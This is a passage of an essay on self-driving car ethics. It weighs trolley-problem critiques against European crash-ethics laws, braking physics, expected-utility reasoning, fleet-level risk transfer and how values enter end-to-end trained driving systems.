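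This is a good reason to run surveys, but it doesn't answer Harris, who was asking whether a rule would be right, not whether it would work. The threat of opting out also gives passengers much more weight than pedestrians, because passengers can refuse to ride, while pedestrians can't refuse to share the street with the cars except by getting a law passed.

Collecting millions of answers about particular crashes also creates a practical problem, because few members of the public could check what rule a company or government had drawn from them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* considers a proposal to use the veil to choose general principles for AI instead. People can read a principle and argue about it, and lawmakers can write it into a statute.

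### What lawmakers chose

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, which published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. The commission said nobody can standardise a real choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. It prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age or sex in an unavoidable accident. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It said people who help create the risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

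Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made only some of these recommendations binding. A car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage, and the system must put human life above everything else. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law has no rule on whether ten people count for more than one, so it doesn't settle the case that opens Greene's article.

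A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles also bans weighing people by personal characteristics. It forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of protecting those outside, which appears to rule out the policy Mercedes briefly seemed to announce in 2016. The regulation doesn't require a utilitarian car, since a manufacturer could comply by giving everyone equal weight without programming the car to save the greater number.

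European lawmakers have thus agreed more on which factors a car must ignore than on how it should choose. They also rejected the preference for saving the young that the Moral Machine had found in much of the world, so they were not just following the poll. But if most people prefer equal treatment when it is an option, the ban may still be popular.

A law can also change what people think is right. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, the legal scholar Bert Huang (2019) cites his earlier experiment, in which people's intuitions about a runaway train could shift once they knew the law. If this holds for cars, lawmakers may not have to wait for full agreement, because a reasonable rule could help create it. But the same effect could make people more comfortable with a bad rule.

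### Do ethicists agree about ordinary driving?

Most of this disagreement is about cases in which someone has to die. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked whether experts also disagree about ordinary traffic. They analysed responses from 457 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. Each scholar judged two short stories, presented either as text or as an animated video. In one, a mother driving her child to school reaches a yellow light. The researchers varied whether she was caring or abusive, whether she stopped or sped up, and whether there was a minor collision. Participants rated her behaviour from 1 to 10.

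Cecchini and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort almost all the ethicists into three groups of similar size, according to whether they cared most about character, rules or consequences. Those who cared most about rules were not significantly harder on a driver who broke one, nor were those who cared most about consequences significantly harder on a driver who had a collision. The researchers concluded that ethicists tend to agree about everyday cases despite holding different theories, and that designers could base a car's decisions on these shared judgments.

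This is encouraging, but failing to find a difference is weaker than finding evidence of agreement. For some of their other null results, the researchers ran a further statistical test to check whether the data favoured no effect, but they don't report one for the differences between theories. The format of the story also mattered a great deal. Ethicists who watched the videos rated drivers who obeyed the rules 1.66 points higher than drivers who broke them, while those who read the text rated them 1.37 points lower. A designer who wanted to know how much experts value obeying traffic rules would get opposite answers from the two groups.

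Character had the clearest effect. Good people were rated 2.39 points higher than bad people, while the gap between drivers who avoided a collision and drivers who didn't was 1.05 points. But all the drivers in the stories were human. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style, such as how it accelerates and brakes, could play a similar role to character, but they didn't test this. They also didn't ask anyone for specific amounts, such as how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

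## Are trolley problems the wrong way to think about self-driving cars?

A week after *Science* published Greene's commentary, the programmer Edward Ream wrote on his blog that it and the research paper published with it were "epic fails". He thought a self-driving car could come upon five pedestrians unexpectedly only if it had malfunctioned or was going too fast for its sensors. In either case, it should slam on the brakes and sound the horn, which would reduce the energy of the crash and give people time to move. Ream thought this would never lead to a lawsuit, while swerving into a wall almost certainly would.

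The claim about malfunctions is too strong. A child can step out from behind a parked van just in front of a car that is working perfectly, and even at 30 km/h a car needs more than four metres to stop after the brakes engage.

Ream also asked why, if the dilemma is real, human drivers don't worry about it. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) summarises a good answer from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids. A human driver has to react in an instant, and the law makes some allowance for that. A carmaker decides how the car will respond long before, in a laboratory or a design meeting, and does so for every car of the same design.

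### How much does braking settle?

Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, nevertheless reached much the same conclusion as Ream, and supported it with physics. Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. If together they require more grip than the tyre has, it starts to slide, and a sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one. So a car that swerves must either brake less hard or risk a skid.

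In a simplified calculation, steering while braking lengthens a car's stopping distance by about 3 metres. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and its tyres can provide at most 7.84 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. Under full braking it stops in 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7.84), or about 12.3 metres. If it uses 60% of its grip to steer, it has 80% left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). Stopping then takes about 15.4 metres.

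If five pedestrians are 10 metres ahead and the car brakes in a straight line, it hits them at about 22 km/h. If it swerves, it moves somewhat more than 1.5 metres sideways by the time it reaches them. That might be enough to miss them, but the car would still hit anyone standing in its new path at nearly 30 km/h.

Davnall cites a study in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. But the difference in speed here is only about 8 km/h, which probably isn't enough to make hitting one person as bad as hitting five. The physics is a reason to brake, but it doesn't settle Greene's five-against-one case.

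Davnall therefore relies on a second argument, about the information available to the car. Its sensors view a crowd from the side and can't count people hidden behind others or detect who is frail. Pedestrians may jump out of the way, which is harder when a car swerves than when it brakes in a straight line. The verge may hide a ditch, and a car that skids may spin and take the impact on its side. In one set of figures Davnall quotes, a driver's risk of death at 30 mph was 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact. Street cameras and government databases could give the car more information about the people around it, but that would require constant surveillance of everyone.

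This makes a strong case for braking by default, though perhaps not for braking "always", as Davnall puts it. It also covers only single-vehicle crashes. If a truck swerves into the car's lane, braking does little to soften the collision. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a truck is following too closely, hard braking protects whatever is ahead but endangers the people in the car. Davnall finds no easy answer to such cases, and defends the emergency stop there as "at least good enough to be worth considering".

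The public may also like the rule of braking in a straight line. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this gave the best result. But this rule is still a moral algorithm, because it leaves the risk with whoever is in front of the car.

### Can a case matter if it never happens?

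Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases would be useful even if Ream is right and no car ever faces a sacrificial dilemma, where every available action kills or seriously harms someone. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles take up no space. This is false of every real gas, but the law still describes real gases quite well. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether that feature makes a moral difference.

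In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. A rule that only minimised harm would require the car to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, so something other than the amount of harm must matter, presumably the difference between killing people and letting them die.

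Foot drew this distinction to explain why the tram driver may steer towards one man while a surgeon may not kill a patient for his organs. The driver kills someone either way, but the surgeon would kill one person to avoid letting five die. Greene's car resembles the tram because it kills either its passenger or the pedestrians, whereas Keeling's car could stay out of someone else's accident. An engineer told only to minimise casualties would treat the two cases alike.

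Keeling uses the example against the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his co-authors, who had called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" for any driver. He takes them to mean that only harm matters morally, which is a stronger claim than the one he quotes. The example does work against anyone who proposes minimising casualties as a complete rule.

### Uncertain outcomes and ordinary driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a subtler version of the objection that trolley cases won't happen. As Keeling explains, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, while a car going fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have the control to choose. Himmelreich thinks the debate should focus instead on what he calls mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across traffic.

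These situations also involve moral choices. A person can slow down "a bit" at a crosswalk, but a company has to decide how much, and its decision applies to every car it runs. Himmelreich also points to a bad incentive in American law that no trolley case would have revealed. Damages for a death depend partly on the victim's lost income, so a company trying to limit its costs would have a reason to drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

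Some engineers share Himmelreich's priorities. Stephen Zoepf, who ran Stanford's centre for automotive research, called agonising over the trolley problem "not productive" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, shortly before Greene appeared at Stanford in 2017. Zoepf wanted to know how much risk society would accept and how fast self-driving cars should be allowed to go. Greene was by then making a similar point about overtaking cyclists, so he and Himmelreich disagree less about which problems matter than about whether trolley cases help with them.

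A further worry is that people in trolley cases know what will happen, while real drivers deal in probabilities. Nyholm and Smids call the two kinds of reasoning "categorically different". Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = Σ (probability of each outcome × its moral value)

He says trolley cases bear only on the second term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking gives each of two pedestrians a 10% chance of dying, and that swerving gives the passenger a 15% chance. If all lives count equally, swerving is better, with 0.15 expected deaths against 0.20. If the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much, the weighted figure for swerving rises to 0.225, and braking is better. Engineers can estimate the percentages through testing, but they can't use testing to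 determine how much the passenger should count.

This answer is good but incomplete, because risk can also matter in itself. Many people would find it worse to kill one particular person for certain than to expose a hundred people to a 1% risk each, though the expected number of deaths is the same. We can't learn what they think about this difference from cases where the outcomes are certain. Davnall makes a related point with an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small risk that a worker will die, but nobody sensible describes this as trading a life for entertainment. People argue instead about how much to spend on safety.

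Himmelreich's last objection is political. People disagree deeply about these dilemmas, so he thinks society needs a compromise it can accept rather than one person's moral answer. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad public support, but denies that support is enough, since a majority might choose something immoral. He adds that moral arguments also underlie the laws against theft and murder, which most people accept. That comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because people agree far more about murder than about how much a car should protect its passenger.

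### Are the dilemmas any use to engineers?

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), De Freitas and colleagues argued that arguments based on trolley dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and are an inappropriate way to make decisions about safety. They wanted engineers and policymakers to disregard them. Keeling, responding to an earlier draft, compared this to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver, because nobody should expect a thought experiment to improve a car's brakes.

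Keeling does reject one common use of trolley cases. Some philosophers had designed algorithms that take a crash as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling thinks these fail because they need survival chances that a car won't know. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a similar objection to using trolley cases to check whether an algorithm is ethical. On this view, the cases can still be used to test a principle.

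The critics also made concessions. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony, then chief technology officer of a company in the field, and De Freitas (2019) worried that publicity about the dilemmas was making people distrust the cars. But they acknowledged that developers may teach cars to prioritize detecting and avoiding pedestrians over parked cars. That ranking is so obvious that it hardly seems like an ethical decision, but ranking cyclists against passengers would be the same kind of decision and much harder to agree on.

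In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and colleagues proposed that regulators test a self-driving car's common sense as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. When a person passes a driving test, examiners presume that they have the common sense to handle situations the test left out, but a self-driving car shouldn't get that presumption. The team wanted to change the premises of the old dilemmas substantially but keep their purpose of finding out how a driver behaves. These tests would be much more useful to a regulator than dilemmas about concrete walls, but examiners would still need to decide what counts as sensible when caution towards one person means more risk for another.

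Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest making that task easier by asking which behaviour is *unacceptable*, since they don't expect agreement on what is right. European lawmakers have done something like this with their bans on weighing people by personal characteristics.

### The bull-bar argument

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan made their case to engineers in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019). Fitting or banning bull bars changes who gets hurt over thousands of crashes, even though no one chooses a victim in any particular crash. In *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026), Gibea and Uszkai describe the European rule on bull bars as a deliberate transfer of risk from pedestrians to the people inside vehicles.

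Software can shift risk in the same way, through how far a car keeps from the kerb or how early it slows down. Ratios that Bonnefon and his co-authors used elsewhere illustrate how large the shift could be. If a fleet caused 240 deaths, with one passenger killed for every two pedestrians, 80 passengers and 160 pedestrians would die. At one passenger for every seven pedestrians, a second fleet with the same total would kill 30 passengers and 210 pedestrians. That moves 50 deaths from passengers to pedestrians, though no single crash need look like a trolley problem.

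This seems to me the best reply to the practical objection because it answers nearly all the critics' arguments. It doesn't depend on outcomes known in advance, rare coincidences or a car that can count the people in a crowd. It also changes the purpose of the trolley problem, making the concrete wall a simple picture of a trade-off that really happens across a whole fleet.

There is some evidence that people care about such trade-offs. In a representative German survey by Krügel and Uhl, the manoeuvres people preferred differed significantly from those that would merely avoid collisions, and people were willing to accept some risk to benefit other road users. The researchers suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when people are asked about risk instead of certain death.

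### What cars in service can show

Greene's premise was that cases too rare to worry any one driver become likely across millions of cars. Enough driverless taxis are now on the road to test this against their record. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, and its own analyses have found that they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

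That is strong support for the view that ordinary safety matters most. But even if nobody could find a case in that record where a car chose between victims, it would prove little about Greene's premise. The table shows how many such cases to expect at three assumed rates, using 270 million driverless miles as an example. The worldwide column uses an estimate of 12 trillion miles driven a year from Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, which also suggests the middle rate.

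| Assumed rate of dilemmas | Expected in 270 million miles | Expected worldwide each year, if all cars drove themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per billion miles | 0.27 | 12,000 |
| 1 per 12 billion miles | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 1 per 120 billion miles | 0.002 | 100 |

The last row roughly corresponds to one car in ten million facing a dilemma each year, if each car drives 12,000 miles. Even at the highest of these rates, there is a 76% chance of seeing no cases in 270 million miles. Seeing none in that distance would make it unlikely that dilemmas occur more often than about once in 90 million miles, but we couldn't tell whether they are very rare or never happen.

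Investigators might also miss a case, because a crash report records what a car hit, and they would need the car's own data to work out what it could have hit instead. A single figure for all injury crashes doesn't show who was hurt, so using Waymo's record to test the bull-bar argument would require comparing how injuries divide between passengers, pedestrians and cyclists with how they divide when humans drive.

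Waymo expects a fatal crash. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that the company talks about "when" and not "whether", and plans for it. The plan seems to involve taking cars off the road for a while to test them again, which is sensible but concerns what happens after someone has died.

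Robohub's *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* points out that systems which brake or steer just before a crash could conceivably face the same dilemmas as self-driving cars, yet some were on sale and saving lives before philosophers had resolved them. Airbags also involve safety trade-offs. Society can evidently accept such technology when it makes almost everyone safer.

### Where is the moral algorithm in a trained car?

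Values are fairly easy to locate in a car that plans its actions explicitly. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* proposes that a self-driving car would probably use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions without knowing exactly what is going on. The system estimates probabilities about its surroundings, such as the chance that a pedestrian is about to cross, and updates them as sensor data arrives. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Much of the moral algorithm is in the reward, where someone has set how heavily to penalize a delay compared with a near miss.

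Ethical choices are harder to find in a car trained end to end. A single neural network turns sensor data into driving, and developers can train it on recordings of human drivers, adjusting it until its output more closely matches what the humans did. Nobody has to write a rule about cyclists, but if the recorded drivers pass cyclists too closely, the car will learn to do the same.

Ream expected in 2016 that cars would learn by mimicking standard driving, and thought this removed the dilemma because such a network would hardly ever do anything bizarre. That is plausible in ordinary traffic, but recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples, if any, of a driver facing five pedestrians and a wall. The network's response would therefore depend on how it generalised from other situations, and the developers might not know what it would do until they tested it in simulation.

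A car trained to imitate human drivers also learns their faults. Himmelreich notes that when human drivers decide whether to yield, they treat pedestrians differently according to race, age and income. A developer who removes those examples from the training data, or gives extra weight to careful drivers, is making a moral choice, even though it isn't written down as a rule. This is close to what Greene meant by "training criteria". Developers also make moral choices when they decide how heavily to penalise different mistakes and what tests a car must pass before release.

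Himmelreich had argued that trolley cases suit cars that follow explicit rules but fit badly with neural networks. Keeling agrees that a trained car can't deliberate about principles, but says it doesn't need to. A principle can explain why an action is right even if the car doesn't use it as a procedure, and engineers can use it to judge the car's behaviour. That works best if they can measure the behaviour, for instance by running a trained car past thousands of simulated cyclists and recording the gap it leaves.

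Gibea and Uszkai, philosophers in Bucharest, complain that end-to-end imitation lacks an ethical framework to guide the engineers. They propose one based on phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. A driver with phronesis knows the rules and how to apply them in a particular place. When the light turns green, such a driver moves off quickly in Bucharest but holds back in Thessaloniki, where there are many scooters. Gibea and Uszkai don't think a machine can really be wise, but they think people could pick out and label examples of wise driving in each city and train cars on those.

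That would improve on copying everyone, but someone would still have to decide which drivers are wise, and one of their own examples shows how hard this can be. On a road in Bucharest, some drivers who wanted to turn right queued in the third lane, while others drove ahead in the second and cut across later. The second group may have been jumping the queue, or they may have been making better use of the road, and no traffic rule gave either group priority. Drivers in the queue sometimes blocked them. After several years the authorities put up a barrier that favoured the drivers in the second lane. A car trained on recordings from before the barrier would have learned from both groups, and its developers would have had to decide which group was wise.
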